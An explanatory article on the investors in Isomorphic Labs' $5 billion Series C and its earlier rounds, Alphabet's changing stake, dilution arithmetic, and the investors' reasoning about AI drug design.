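# The investors in Isomorphic Labs' $5 billion Series C and Alphabet's changing role

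## Isomorphic Labs and its three funding rounds

Isomorphic Labs is a London company that uses artificial intelligence to design medicines. Alphabet, Google's parent company, formed it in 2021 out of its AI laboratory DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), and Demis Hassabis heads both organisations. None of Isomorphic's drugs has reached the market. Alphabet supplied all of the company's share capital until March 2025. Since then Isomorphic has raised $7.7 billion by selling shares in three funding rounds open to outsiders. Almost two thirds of that came from the $5 billion round it announced on 17 November 2026.

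### From AlphaFold to a drug company

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body and changing its behaviour, so knowing the protein's shape helps drug designers a great deal. For decades biologists had to work out each shape by slow laboratory methods. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold2 largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from the sequence of amino acids that make it up. Hassabis started from that result when he announced the company in the founding post from Isomorphic Labs (2021). He argued that biology is fundamentally an information processing system, and might therefore share an underlying structure with information science. Mathematicians call such a correspondence an isomorphism, hence the company's name.

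*DeepMind spins out new Alphabet company focused on drug discovery* (Kahn, 2021) described Isomorphic Labs as a for-profit venture that Hassabis would lead "in its initial phase". He still leads it five years later. According to *DeepMind spinout Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1bn* (Pratty, 2026), Colin Murdoch, a former president of Isomorphic, said one practical reason for the separation was that a drug company needs chemists, pharmacologists and biologists, and DeepMind had no career ladder for them. Murdoch also thought a separate company could have a clearer mission and its own culture.

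The two organisations continued to work together, and in May 2024 they released AlphaFold 3, which extended the predictions from proteins to DNA, RNA and the small molecules that bind to proteins. Small molecules matter most for the business because many medicines are small molecules. Isomorphic has since built its own drug design engine, IsoDDE, a set of AI models that predict how candidate molecules behave. Investors in Isomorphic are paying partly for the secrecy of this system. Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* reported that the company was keeping it to itself, which left scientists who develop open-source tools guessing at how to match it.

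### How Isomorphic earns money

Isomorphic designs drugs for large pharmaceutical companies and also develops its own. In a typical partnership, the pharmaceutical company pays a sum upfront, milestone payments if the work reaches agreed points, and royalties (a percentage of sales) if a drug reaches patients.

The first two partnerships date from January 2024 and are the only ones with public prices. Eli Lilly agreed to pay $45 million upfront and up to $1.7 billion in milestones, plus royalties of up to a low double-digit percentage of net sales, according to Isomorphic Labs (2024). Novartis agreed to pay $37.5 million upfront, some of the research costs and up to $1.2 billion in milestones for work on three targets, the molecules in the body that a drug is meant to act on. In February 2025, Novartis added up to three more programmes on the same financial terms. Isomorphic valued the two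 original deals at nearly $3 billion before royalties. The upfront payments total $82.5 million, less than 3% of that figure, and the rest depends on drugs that did not yet exist when the partners signed.

Johnson & Johnson followed in January 2026. Isomorphic Labs (2026) gave no financial terms but said that it makes the predictions and designs on computers, while Johnson & Johnson runs the laboratory tests and takes the programmes forward. The American company Merck (MSD outside North America) became the fourth partner two days after the Series C. Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026) reports an upfront payment of undisclosed size, milestones and royalties for work on a single cancer target. Isomorphic can also choose to pay part of the development costs in exchange for higher royalties, which lets it take on more of the risk if a candidate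 looks good.

Isomorphic pays for every failure in its own programmes, mainly in cancer and immune disease, and keeps the full value of any success. In an early announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2022) cited studies that put the cost of bringing one drug to market above $2.5 billion, and noted that only about 12% of drugs entering clinical trials win approval from the US regulator. At $2.5 billion each, $5 billion would pay for two medicines. *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks* (Dina, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg interview in which Hassabis said he wants a platform that can produce "hundreds of drugs a year". The budget and the goal are compatible only if AI makes drugs far cheaper to develop or far less likely to fail, which is roughly what the investors are betting on.

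The early accounts show a small research company funded by its parent. Sifted's *DeepMind AI drug discovery spinout Isomorphic Labs quadruples R&D spend* (2024) reports no turnover in 2023, research spending of £49 million (up from £12 million a year earlier) and an after-tax loss of £60 million. Headcount rose from 43 to 71 that year, and Endole, a company data service, lists 125 employees for 2024. In August 2024 Isomorphic raised £182 million, more than three times the previous year's loss, by issuing shares to its immediate holding company, a US entity that Alphabet owns. The later $5 billion round is roughly twenty times the size of that share issue.

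### How a venture round works

In a venture round, a private company sells new shares to investors. The lead investor negotiates the price and terms with the company, and the other investors, called participating investors, decide whether to buy on those terms. The lead often invests the most and often asks for a board seat. Two firms that share the lead role are called co-leads. Companies label successive rounds by letter, as Series A, Series B and Series C.

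The price follows from an agreed value for the whole company. Suppose the two sides agree on $900 million before the new money comes in (the pre-money valuation), and investors then add $100 million. The company is now worth $1 billion on paper (the post-money valuation), and the new investors own a tenth of it. Someone who held half the shares before the round and bought none in it now holds 45%. Investors call this fall dilution. To stay at half, that holder would have had to buy half the new shares for $50 million, their pro-rata share of the round.

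Venture investors usually receive preferred shares, which carry rights that ordinary shares lack. The most common is the right to get their money back first if someone buys the company or it closes down. In the example, if the company sold for $300 million, a 10% holder with ordinary shares would get $30 million. An investor with the usual preference could instead take back the full $100 million, leaving $200 million for everybody else. A headline valuation doesn't reflect this difference, because it applies the price of the newest and often best-protected shares to every share in the company, so two rounds at the same valuation can be quite different deals for investors.

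Isomorphic described its Series C as "oversubscribed", meaning that investors offered more money than the company accepted. This is weaker evidence of the company's promise than it sounds, because Isomorphic gave no figure for the excess demand, and a round can also attract too many buyers when the shares are cheap. Requests from existing shareholders for larger allocations would also count towards the excess.

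### The three rounds

Isomorphic's own releases are the best source for who invested when, since press accounts differ on some of the details.

| | First round (Series A) | Series B | Series C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date announced | 31 March 2025 | 12 May 2026 | 17 November 2026 |
| Amount | $600 million | $2.1 billion | $5 billion |
| Lead | Thrive Capital | Thrive Capital | Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital |
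| New investors | Thrive Capital, GV | MGX, Temasek, CapitalG, UK Sovereign AI Fund | Greenoaks, Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz, "several other new investors" |
| Returning investors | Alphabet | Thrive Capital, Alphabet, GV | Alphabet, Thrive Capital, MGX, GV, CapitalG, Temasek, UK Sovereign AI Fund |

In its release, Isomorphic Labs (2025) called the round its "first external funding round". It did not use the label "Series A", which follows from the name of the next round. Accounts differ most on the round's date. Pratty puts it in May 2025, and UKTN's *Isomorphic Labs raises £1.6bn to scale AI drug design engine* (2026) puts it in April. The release is dated Monday 31 March, and BioPharma Dive also reported a Monday announcement.

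CapitalG, the Alphabet venture arm for growth-stage companies, causes similar confusion. The May 2026 release from Isomorphic Labs (2026) lists it as a new investor. Pratty's report of the same round omits it, so a reader relying on that report could easily think CapitalG was a new investor in November. It was new in May only in a narrow sense, because its money comes from Alphabet, which had owned Isomorphic from the beginning.

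Each round was at least twice the size of the one before, and the third came only six months after the second. The Series C is $2 billion larger than Altos Labs' $3 billion round from 2022, which BioSpace described in May 2026 as the largest biotech round to date. The lead investors also changed. Thrive already owned shares when it led the Series B, whereas Greenoaks and Sequoia were new investors in the Series C.

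Press coverage of the Series C has mostly centred on the American venture firms, but the list in the release from Isomorphic Labs (2026) is longer. It has ten names:

- Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, venture firms, as co-leads
- Andreessen Horowitz, also a venture firm, as a new participant
- Alphabet itself
- GV and CapitalG, Alphabet's two venture arms
- Thrive Capital, the venture firm that led both earlier rounds
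- MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi
- Temasek, which belongs to the government of Singapore
- the UK Sovereign AI Fund, which the British government launched in April 2026

The company has not named the "several other new investors", and its release does not indicate the size of their stakes. Any count of the countries or state-owned funds that now have money in Isomorphic is therefore a minimum.

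The release mentions "continued significant investment from Alphabet", then says in a separate sentence that "all existing investors" took part and lists six of them. The six include GV and CapitalG but not Alphabet, although Alphabet has been a shareholder for longer than anyone else. The natural reading is that Alphabet invested directly as well as through its two venture arms, GV and CapitalG, so its money entered the round by three routes. Part of the $5 billion, and of the $7.7 billion raised across all three rounds, therefore came from the company that already owned Isomorphic. The release gives no figure for Alphabet's investment, so outsiders can't tell how large that part is.

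### What the money is for

The company has broadened its stated plans for the money with each round. In 2025 it wanted to develop its design engine, hire, and move its own drugs towards clinical trials. In its May 2026 release, it kept those aims but put more emphasis on scale, with plans to recruit AI, engineering, drug design and clinical staff across its sites in London, Lausanne and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

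Isomorphic Labs plans to spend the Series C money on further work on IsoDDE and on new models that reach "deeper into new biology". It also plans a network of partners to study the mechanisms of disease. This would address a gap in the original idea, since a designer can produce an excellent molecule against a protein that turns out to have little to do with the disease. Some of the money will go to what the release calls global infrastructure for "AI-led bioengineering", which could mean computers, laboratories or both. The remaining plans concern moving drugs from the laboratory to patients. Isomorphic had not announced a first human trial when the round closed, and it is building the organisation it will need to run trials.

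According to Dina, Hassabis told Bloomberg that the money would speed up the move towards trials and take the company beyond small molecules into "pretty much all modalities". Modalities are types of drug, and they include biologics, which are large, complex molecules, such as antibodies, that manufacturers usually grow in living cells. The Johnson & Johnson partnership already covers several modalities, so the company would be expanding work it has already begun. Isomorphic has not said how it will divide the $5 billion among these purposes or how many years the money should last.

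### What the company has not disclosed

The release does not disclose how much any participant paid, including the co-leads, or what stake any of them now holds. It mentions no board seats. It does not specify whether the new shares are preferred or what rights they carry, so the repayment order in a sale is unknown. It also does not specify whether the investors paid the whole sum at once. Biotech investors sometimes pay in instalments that depend on progress, which would make this round a more cautious bet than the headline suggests.

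The valuation is missing too. Bloomberg reported talks at about $50 billion shortly before the announcement, and Dina (2026) relayed that figure on 5 November in *Isomorphic Labs valuation could hit $50bn in a $5bn funding round*. Isomorphic has not confirmed it.

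## How large each investor's stake can be

Isomorphic has not published any investor's stake, but if the reported valuations are roughly right, the $5 billion bought between 9% and 12.5% of the company in total. The new investors shared that stake with Alphabet and the other returning shareholders.

### The valuation reports

The public figures come from two Bloomberg reports, both based on anonymous sources. The first appeared on 8 October 2026, five months after the Series B. Two other articles drew on it, so their different headline figures are not rival estimates. *Alphabet spinoff Isomorphic Labs reportedly raising funding at up to $50B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) relayed a range of $40 billion to $50 billion and noted that Bloomberg had given neither the size of the round nor the likely investors. *Alphabet’s biolab in funding talks at $40B valuation* (Gonzalez, 2026) gave only the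 lower figure.

董's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *估值至少达400亿美元！Alphabet旗下AI 药物研发公司Isomorphic Labs正就融资进行谈判*, gives a fuller account of the sourcing. People familiar with the matter had told Bloomberg that the talks were at an early stage and that details could change, and Isomorphic had not responded to a request for comment. 董 also called the range a sharp increase on the Series B. It may well have been, but there is no public figure to compare it with, because Hassabis declined to give the valuation or Alphabet's stake at the time of that round.

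Bloomberg's second report, on 4 November, put the round at about $5 billion and the valuation at about $50 billion. According to Dina, Bloomberg's sources again warned that the deal had not closed and could change, and The Next Web had not independently verified the report. The company did not disclose a valuation when the round closed on 17 November, according to Dina, who cites Bloomberg. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) cites Reuters as reporting that the company refused to disclose one.

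The November sources correctly reported the size of the round almost two weeks before the announcement, so they probably knew the deal well. Their $50 billion valuation is therefore the best available, but it predates the closing, and later articles that repeat it add no new evidence. Neither Deutscher nor Dina specifies whether the reported valuations are pre-money or post-money, a difference of $5 billion.

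Gaps like this are common for private companies. In *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups*, Maréchal, Mermoud and colleagues (2024) found that Crunchbase, a commercial database of company funding, had an exhaustive record of funding rounds but was missing many of the valuations. They estimated the missing valuations with machine learning.

### The fraction of the company sold

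Suppose a company has N shares before a round and sells M new ones at a price p. The investors pay p × M, and the post-money valuation is p × (N + M). Dividing the first by the second cancels the price and leaves the fraction of the enlarged company that the round sold, called *d* here:

*d* = new money / post-money valuation = M / (N + M)

If $50 billion is the post-money valuation, *d* is 5/50, or 10%. If it is the pre-money valuation, the post-money valuation is $55 billion and *d* is 5/55, or 9.1%. At $40 billion, the lower end of the October range, *d* is 12.5% if the valuation is post-money and 11.1% if it is pre-money.

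| Reported figure | Post-money valuation | Fraction sold (*d*) | Stake that $1 billion buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion, post-money | $40 billion | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| $40 billion, pre-money | $45 billion | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| $50 billion, post-money | $50 billion | 10% | 2% |
| $50 billion, pre-money | $55 billion | 9.1% | 1.8% |

The $5 billion figure comes from Isomorphic, the valuations come from press reports, and the percentages are calculated from these figures. The calculations assume that the company issued new shares for the full amount at one price. If investors are paying in instalments and have paid half so far, then at a $45 billion pre-money valuation they hold 2.5/47.5 of the company, or 5.3%, until they pay the rest.

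### The limit on the new investors

A new investor has no existing shares, so its stake is the amount it invests divided by the post-money valuation. At $50 billion post-money, $1 billion buys 2% of Isomorphic. A new investor would have to put in $2.5 billion, half the round, to get 5%.

Greenoaks, Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz and the unnamed new investors together must have bought less than *d* in this round, because *d* is everything the company sold, and Alphabet and all six other existing investors bought part of it. At a $50 billion post-money valuation, *d* is 10%, so the two co-leads cannot both hold 5%, since that would leave nothing for anyone else.

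The limit depends on the post-money valuation, but not on how the investors divided the round. If that valuation were $25 billion, far below any reported figure, *d* would be 20%. The limit covers only shares sold in the round. A new investor could have bought more from an employee or an earlier backer, although Isomorphic has announced no such sale.

The stake of a returning outside investor such as Thrive Capital includes shares from earlier rounds as well as the Series C. Nobody has published the prices of the Series A and Series B, so the percentage of the company that the $2.7 billion raised in those rounds bought can't be calculated, nor can the combined stake of all outside investors.

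### What happens to an existing holder

Take a shareholder who owned a fraction *s* of the company before the round and buys a fraction *f* of the new shares. The old holding is *s* × N shares and the purchase is *f* × M shares. Dividing their sum by the new total, N + M, gives the new stake:

*s'* = *s*(1 − *d*) + *f* × *d*

The first term is the old stake after dilution, and the second is the stake bought in the round. Subtracting *s* from both sides gives the change:

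*s'* − *s* = *d*(*f* − *s*)

Since *d* is positive, the stake falls only if *f* is smaller than *s*, meaning the holder bought less than its pro-rata share. The stake stays the same if the two are equal and rises if *f* is larger. An outside investor that owned 3% before the round and bought 6% of the round for $300 million would end up with 3.3% if *d* were 10%.

A large holder finds it much harder to maintain its percentage. Suppose that Alphabet, counting its venture arms, owned 80% of Isomorphic before the Series C and bought 30% of the round, with *d* at 10%. (Neither the 80% nor the 30% is a reported figure.) Dilution would reduce the 80% to 72%, and the purchase would add three percentage points, leaving Alphabet with 75%. It would have spent $1.5 billion and still lost five percentage points. Holding its stake at 80% would have cost $4 billion, leaving only $1 billion of the round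 for other investors. The "continued significant investment from Alphabet" described in Isomorphic Labs' release is therefore compatible with a falling stake.

Alphabet's stake fell from 80% to 75% without losing value. At a pre-money valuation of $45 billion, the 80% was worth $36 billion on paper. After the round, the 75% is worth $37.5 billion, and the increase equals the $1.5 billion Alphabet invested. If Alphabet had bought nothing, it would have held 72% of a $50 billion company, a stake still worth $36 billion. Dilution reduces the value of an existing holder's stake only if the company sells the new shares too cheaply. The holder does give up part of any later gain and, if every share has one vote, part of its voting power.

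For that hypothetical 80% holder, the amount it invests affects its new stake more than the exact valuation does. With *f* fixed at 30%, the four readings in the table give a stake between 73.8% and 75.5%. With *d* fixed at 10%, the stake could range from 72%, if the holder bought nothing, to just under 82%, if it bought almost the whole round. Knowing how much Alphabet invested would therefore help outsiders more than confirming the $50 billion.

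The same formula shows how slowly a large majority disappears. If the 80% holder buys nothing and the company keeps selling 10% of itself, the stake falls as follows:

| Rounds completed | Stake of a holder that buys nothing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 1 | 72% |
| 2 | 64.8% |
| 3 | 58.3% |
| 4 | 52.5% |
| 5 | 47.2% |

Five such rounds would bring the holder's stake below half. Each round removes a tenth of what is left, so the drop shrinks from eight percentage points in the first round to about five in the fifth. At a *d* of 12.5%, four rounds would be enough. If the holder bought 30% of every round, its stake would stay above half until the ninth, and if it bought half of every round, its stake would never fall below 50%. Over many rounds the stake moves towards *f*, because each round replaces a little of the old holding with the holder's share of the new round.

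Alphabet bought in earlier rounds, and 董 relays a report that it supplied a large part of the $2.1 billion Series B. The *f* = 0 case therefore looks unrealistic for Alphabet and is better read as the fastest possible dilution at a given *d*.

### Why the headline valuation can mislead

The calculations above count only shares, so they don't measure a stake's value or voting power. The headline valuation doesn't measure these either, because it applies the price of the newest shares to every share, regardless of the rights each carries.

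Repayment rights usually make the largest difference to value. Suppose that only the Series C investors have the usual preference and that the round valued Isomorphic at $50 billion post-money. They would do better to take back their $5 billion if the company sold for less than $50 billion, and to take their tenth of the price if it sold for more. Their 10% is therefore worth more than 10% held in ordinary shares, and the gap is widest when the sale price is low.

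Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) measured this effect in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*. For 135 American unicorns (private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion), they read the terms of each class of shares in legal filings, valued each class separately, and compared the total with the reported valuation. On average the reported post-money valuation was 48% above their estimate of fair value, and for 14 companies it was more than double.

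Most of the companies had given their recent investors major protections. Gornall and Strebulaev found that 30% had put those investors ahead of all others in the repayment order, 24% had let them veto a stock market listing at a low price, and 15% had guaranteed them a minimum return if the company listed. These groups can overlap. Ordinary shares, which had none of these protections, were overvalued by 56%. After adjusting for the terms, the two economists valued 65 of the 135 companies below $1 billion. *Exploring the Intricacies of Venture Capital Valuations*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, quotes them as calling such financial structures "grossly misunderstood not just by outsiders, but even by sophisticated insiders".

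If the average applied to Isomorphic, a reported valuation of $50 billion would correspond to a fair value of about $34 billion. That isn't a reliable estimate, because the sample was American and is several years old, a few extreme companies can pull up an average, and Isomorphic's terms are unknown. Investors who expected many competing bids may also have accepted weaker protections to get into the round. Still, the study suggests that multiplying $50 billion by a shareholder's percentage may overstate the value of their holding, particularly if they own ordinary shares, as employees often do.

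An investor's share of the votes can also differ from its stake. Some companies issue one class of shares with ten votes each and another with one. An investor whose ten-vote shares made up 45% of such a company would have 89% of the votes if everyone else held one-vote shares. Preferred investors may also have a veto over particular decisions, however small their stake. Alphabet would therefore not necessarily lose control just because its stake fell below half.

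Employee options complicate the share count. Young companies recruit staff partly by granting them options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Investors normally calculate their stakes on a "fully diluted" basis, which counts all options as shares. If a company has 90 shares and 10 options outstanding, an investor with 10 shares owns 11.1% of the company today, but 10% on a fully diluted basis. Press reports rarely specify which percentage they are quoting.

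Options can also reduce existing holders' stakes below what the formula gives. Investors often ask a company to set aside more options before they invest, so that only existing shareholders are diluted. If Isomorphic had set aside new options equal to 5% of the enlarged company, the hypothetical 80% holder that bought 30% of the round would end with 71% on a fully diluted basis, instead of 75%.

### Documents that would give the true figures

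The capitalisation table, a company's internal list of every holder, share and option, would settle most of these questions. The subscription agreement for the round would add the share price, the amount each investor agreed to pay and any instalments, but both documents are normally private.

Some of the same information may become public through company filings. A British company that issues shares has to file a return of allotment at Companies House, the UK company register, normally within a month. The return gives the number and class of the new shares, the price paid for each, and the total number of shares in issue. Multiplying the price by the total gives a valuation that excludes options. The return doesn't name the buyers, but the annual confirmation statement covers shareholders and their holdings. The articles of association, the company's public rulebook, set out repayment and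 voting rights.

This helps only if the investors bought shares in the British company itself. In 2024 Isomorphic's immediate owner was a US entity belonging to Alphabet, and the release does not specify which company issued the Series C shares. If a company above the British one issued them, the UK filings might show only money arriving from a parent. If that parent is a US corporation, its charter would be the document to look for, because a charter normally sets out the original price and repayment rights of each class of preferred shares, though it would not list who owns them.

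## The new investors: Greenoaks, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz

Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the Series C, and Andreessen Horowitz joined on the terms they had negotiated. All three are American venture firms that became known for investing in software and internet companies, although Andreessen Horowitz also has a separate fund for biology and health. In the release, Greenoaks and Sequoia praise Isomorphic's technology and team, but neither mentions a particular drug.

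The new investors in November were making a kind of investment that much of the biotech market had turned away from. Ben Zercher, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, told BioSpace in May 2026 that over the previous two years AI drug developers had come under pressure to replace "platform promises" with "clinical specificity", meaning particular drugs for particular diseases. Investors had shifted money towards companies with drugs in later stages of testing. BioSpace treated Isomorphic as an exception and attributed this to Alphabet's backing and a "DeepMind halo".

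### What leading the round signals

A new investor has no reason to want a high price. Suppose Isomorphic was really worth $30 billion before the round, but the co-leads agreed to value it at $45 billion. An investor that paid $1 billion would own 2% of a company worth $35 billion, including the new cash. That stake would be worth $700 million, unless special repayment rights made up some of the difference.

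Existing shareholders who buy into a new round have mixed incentives, because they want a low price as buyers but a high price protects their old shares from dilution. A shareholder that buys its pro-rata share is indifferent to the price, since it gets back as an owner whatever it overpays as a buyer. One that buys less gains from a high price. Thrive Capital already held shares when it led the Series B, so the Series C price, which two new investors accepted, is somewhat better evidence than the Series B price of what outsiders think the company is worth.

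It is still imperfect evidence. In a popular round, the lead role can go to whichever firm is most optimistic, a problem economists call the winner's curse. The co-leads may also have accepted a high valuation in return for strong repayment rights. Isomorphic has not described how the parties reached the price, and Greenoaks and Sequoia may have had little room to negotiate.

Lead investors normally study a company's confidential data before they commit. EconoTimes' *Isomorphic Labs Raises $5 Billion to Advance AI Drug Programs* (2026) notes that the announcement named no drug candidates and gave no detailed preclinical data. If the co-leads saw such data, their decision to invest is indirect evidence that it looked good. The strength of that evidence depends on who examined the data for them, since judging early results in cancer or immunology takes different skills from judging a software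 company.

A firm that joins a round without leading it accepts the lead investor's price and often relies partly on the lead's research. Andreessen Horowitz's participation is therefore weaker evidence about the valuation than the co-leads' is, even though the firm is the only one of the three with a dedicated biology fund. It may have wanted a small holding, or it may have wanted to lead and lost out.

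Judging by normal practice, the co-leads probably wrote the largest cheques among the new investors, though Alphabet could have invested more than either of them. Venture funds often limit a single company to between 10% and 20% of the fund, and under such a limit a $1 billion cheque would require a fund of $5 billion to $10 billion. Early-stage funds are rarely that large. The money more likely came from growth funds, which buy into bigger and older companies, or from special-purpose vehicles, which a firm sets up to collect money from its clients for one deal. The need for such large sums may explain why the round had two leads.

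### Greenoaks and drug discovery as an optimisation problem

Neil Mehta and Benny Peretz founded Greenoaks, a San Francisco firm, in 2012. It makes large investments in relatively few companies. Its best-known investments include Coupang, a South Korean online retailer, and Rippling, which sells payroll and personnel software. In 2023 Greenoaks led a $500 million round in Rippling within days of the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which Rippling had used to process its customers' payrolls.

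Isomorphic looks very different from those two companies, which had customers and revenue to examine, and Greenoaks isn't known for investing in biotech. A closer precedent is Safe Superintelligence, the AI laboratory that Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI. Greenoaks reportedly led its $2 billion round in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion, when it had no product. In both cases Greenoaks was paying for a research team and the chance that the team's methods would work.

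In Isomorphic Labs' November release, Mehta called drug discovery and development "an optimization challenge of almost infinite scale". He said Isomorphic was building deep learning systems that can predict complex biological behaviour with "remarkable accuracy" and "systematically map the path to new medicines".

An optimisation problem has a set of options, a score for each option, and a method of searching for the best score. Here the options are molecules. Isomorphic Labs' *Our Tech* puts the number of possible drug-like molecules at about 10^60, far too many for scientists to make and test. A computer that checked a billion molecules a second would need more than 10^43 years to check them all. IsoDDE instead generates promising designs, predicts their properties and refines them, so most of the search takes place among molecules that nobody has made.

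Mehta's argument holds only if the predicted scores track laboratory results. This is hard because a search for the highest score also tends to find molecules whose scores are too high by mistake. Suppose that true quality and predicted quality both follow a bell curve across molecules, with a correlation of 0.5. The best-scoring of 1,000 molecules will have a predicted quality about 3.2 standard deviations above average, but its true quality will be only about 1.6 above average. The table shows what happens with a larger search or a better model.

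| Correlation between prediction and truth | Molecules searched | Predicted quality of the top molecule | Its expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

In this simplified example, the accurate model finds a better molecule among 1,000 candidates than the weaker model finds among a million. So the number of possible molecules, which Mehta stresses, matters less to the investment than the accuracy he claims for the models. Accuracy is also hardest to maintain on molecules unlike those in the training data, where it would be most valuable.

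The score also has to cover everything else that makes a molecule a usable drug. A molecule that binds tightly to its target is useless if it's toxic or if the body breaks it down too quickly. In an April 2025 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *The Quest to ‘Solve All Diseases’ with AI*, Max Jaderberg, then Isomorphic's chief AI officer and now its president, said that AlphaFold was "just part of the story" and that Isomorphic would probably need about half a dozen more breakthroughs of that kind. Each would have to make it possible to predict a different core aspect of biology or chemistry about as accurately as an experiment.

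Each model has to be more accurate when a company relies on several at once. Suppose a molecule has to pass six tests, and a different model predicts each one. If 90% of the molecules that each model approves pass its test, and the errors are independent, only 53% of the molecules approved by all six models will pass every test. At 99%, the figure rises to 94%. Even 53% would be very useful to a chemist choosing what to make next and would save time, but the models have to be very accurate before a company can skip the experiments.

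Mehta's sentence covers both discovering and developing medicines, and even a perfect molecular design engine would solve only part of that problem, because development includes trials in humans. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Fiona Marshall, president of biomedical research at Novartis, thought AI might eventually take five years off the average discovery timeline but could not bypass human safety trials. Novartis is one of Isomorphic's partners, so Marshall has no obvious reason to play down what AI can do. Jaderberg also told Fortune that it was "humbling when rubber meets the road" in laboratory work.

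The comparison with software companies also fails here. Rippling can sell the same program to another customer at little extra cost, see within days whether a change works, and fix mistakes after release. Isomorphic can reuse its engine on another disease just as cheaply, but each resulting drug needs its own laboratory work, manufacturing and trials. A mistake may show up only years later, in patients. The engine could therefore have the economics of software without the company as a whole having them.

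Isomorphic's stated ambition has still grown. In January, Fortune reported that Hassabis wanted a process that would generate "dozens of drugs each year". By November, in the Bloomberg interview that Dina summarises, he was talking about hundreds. The company had not announced a first human trial in between. A larger target greatly increases the potential return, but it also makes trials a tighter constraint, because somebody has to fund and run them for every drug.

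### Sequoia Capital and the case for general models

Sequoia Capital was founded in 1972 and invests in companies at every stage, from new start-ups to those close to a stock market listing. It was an early investor in Apple and in Google, which later became Alphabet's main business. Stephanie Zhan of Sequoia, who hosted the podcast with Jaderberg, said in it that the firm was also the first investor in Atari. DeepMind later used Atari's games for some of its first well-known AI research.

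In 2021 Sequoia set up a permanent fund, which suits a slow business such as drug development. Most venture funds have to return their clients' money after about ten years, and a new drug can easily take longer than that to reach patients. Sequoia's permanent fund has no fixed end date, so it can keep shares long after a company lists on the stock market. Isomorphic's release doesn't specify which Sequoia fund bought the shares.

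Sequoia partner Konstantine Buhler said in the release that Isomorphic was "building foundational technology for the future of medicine", and he called using AI to improve human health one of the most important challenges of this generation. He was more cautious than Mehta, since he made no claim about how accurate the models are. He also praised the company's "growing portfolio of drug candidates", while Mehta did not mention its drugs.

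Sequoia had followed the company for some time. The podcast came out within weeks of Isomorphic's first external round, 19 months before Sequoia became a shareholder. The interview gives a fuller version of the technical case than either statement in the release, though most of it comes from an Isomorphic executive talking to a friendly host. Sequoia had heard these arguments and chosen to publicise them, but the interview doesn't establish which of them persuaded the firm to invest.

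Jaderberg argued mainly for general models. He said that many earlier uses of machine learning in drug design relied on what he called local models. Researchers fit a small neural network to data on one target or one class of molecules, then used its predictions to choose the next round of designs. Each new project needed new data and a new model. Isomorphic set out from the start to build models that work for any target without retraining, and Jaderberg gave AlphaFold 3 as the main example. According to Sequoia Capital's summary of the interview, this cut the time needed to understand how molecules interact from months to minutes.

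Generality matters to an investor because it spreads the cost of the research. A local model is worth roughly as much as the project it serves, whereas a general one could contribute to every project the company starts, including those for partners. That would help justify a valuation in the tens of billions for a company with no drug in trials. Generality also makes the investment more fragile, because a weakness in a shared model would affect many projects at once.

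The interview also explains why AI researchers with a background in games ended up designing drugs. Before joining Isomorphic, Jaderberg worked at DeepMind on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying things and receiving a grade. The method only requires a way to judge attempts, so it suits drug design, where nobody knows the best molecule in advance but a laboratory can test a proposed one. However, a laboratory test costs money and can take weeks, while games give a grade almost immediately and for free. The approach therefore depends, like Mehta's argument, on accurate predictive models, which would let the system grade most of its own attempts.

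Jaderberg compared the breakthrough he expected in drug design with "Move 37", which DeepMind's AlphaGo program played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Human experts first took the move for a mistake, but it turned out to be very strong. A drug design engine might likewise propose a molecule that no chemist would have considered, though it would take years of testing, rather than the rest of a game, to find out whether the idea was good.

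Sequoia has also featured the founders of Chai Discovery, a competitor of Isomorphic that uses AI to design drugs, on its podcast. The episode's title, *Chai Discovery’s Bitter Lesson*, refers to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods using more computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise. Chai's founders argue that the same is true of drug design, so more data, bigger models and more computing power will keep improving the results.

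In support, they report that when Chai designed antibodies from scratch, the hit rate (the fraction of designs that worked in a first laboratory test) rose from below 0.1% to 16%. A laboratory would have to test about 1,000 designs to expect one hit at 0.1%, but only six or seven at 16%. This is good evidence that AI can make early drug discovery much faster, though the test doesn't show whether an antibody is safe or treats a disease. The result also suggests that Isomorphic isn't alone in making such progress, which matters to anyone paying for its technical lead.

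Chai wants to supply tools to the pharmaceutical industry without competing with it, while Isomorphic also develops its own drugs. Isomorphic's approach offers a larger reward for each success but requires far more capital, which is one reason a $5 billion round makes sense for it.

Buhler also made a broader argument about AI at a Sequoia conference in San Francisco on 20 April 2026, where Hassabis was among more than 150 founders and researchers. According to Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026), Buhler argued that AI would do to cognitive work what the Industrial Revolution did to manual labour, on a larger scale and at a faster pace. Sequoia may see drug design as one more kind of expert work that machines will do cheaply, though this is an inference. The argument fits the design stage well but clinical trials less well, because much of the time in trials goes on recruiting patients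 and waiting for outcomes.

### Andreessen Horowitz and its fund with Eli Lilly

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) in 2009. It invests much more broadly than Greenoaks, with separate teams for areas such as software infrastructure, consumer applications, defence, and biology and health. The release lists the firm as a participant but includes no statement from it, so its reasons for investing are less clear than those of the co-leads.

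Andreessen Horowitz's reasons for investing most likely came from its bio and health team. The firm raised its first biology fund in 2015, and the team has long argued that biology is moving from trial and error to engineering. On this view, a drug company can build tools that improve with each project, while older companies largely started again with each new drug. Hassabis made a related case when he founded Isomorphic, and the team has backed several other AI drug companies on similar reasoning.

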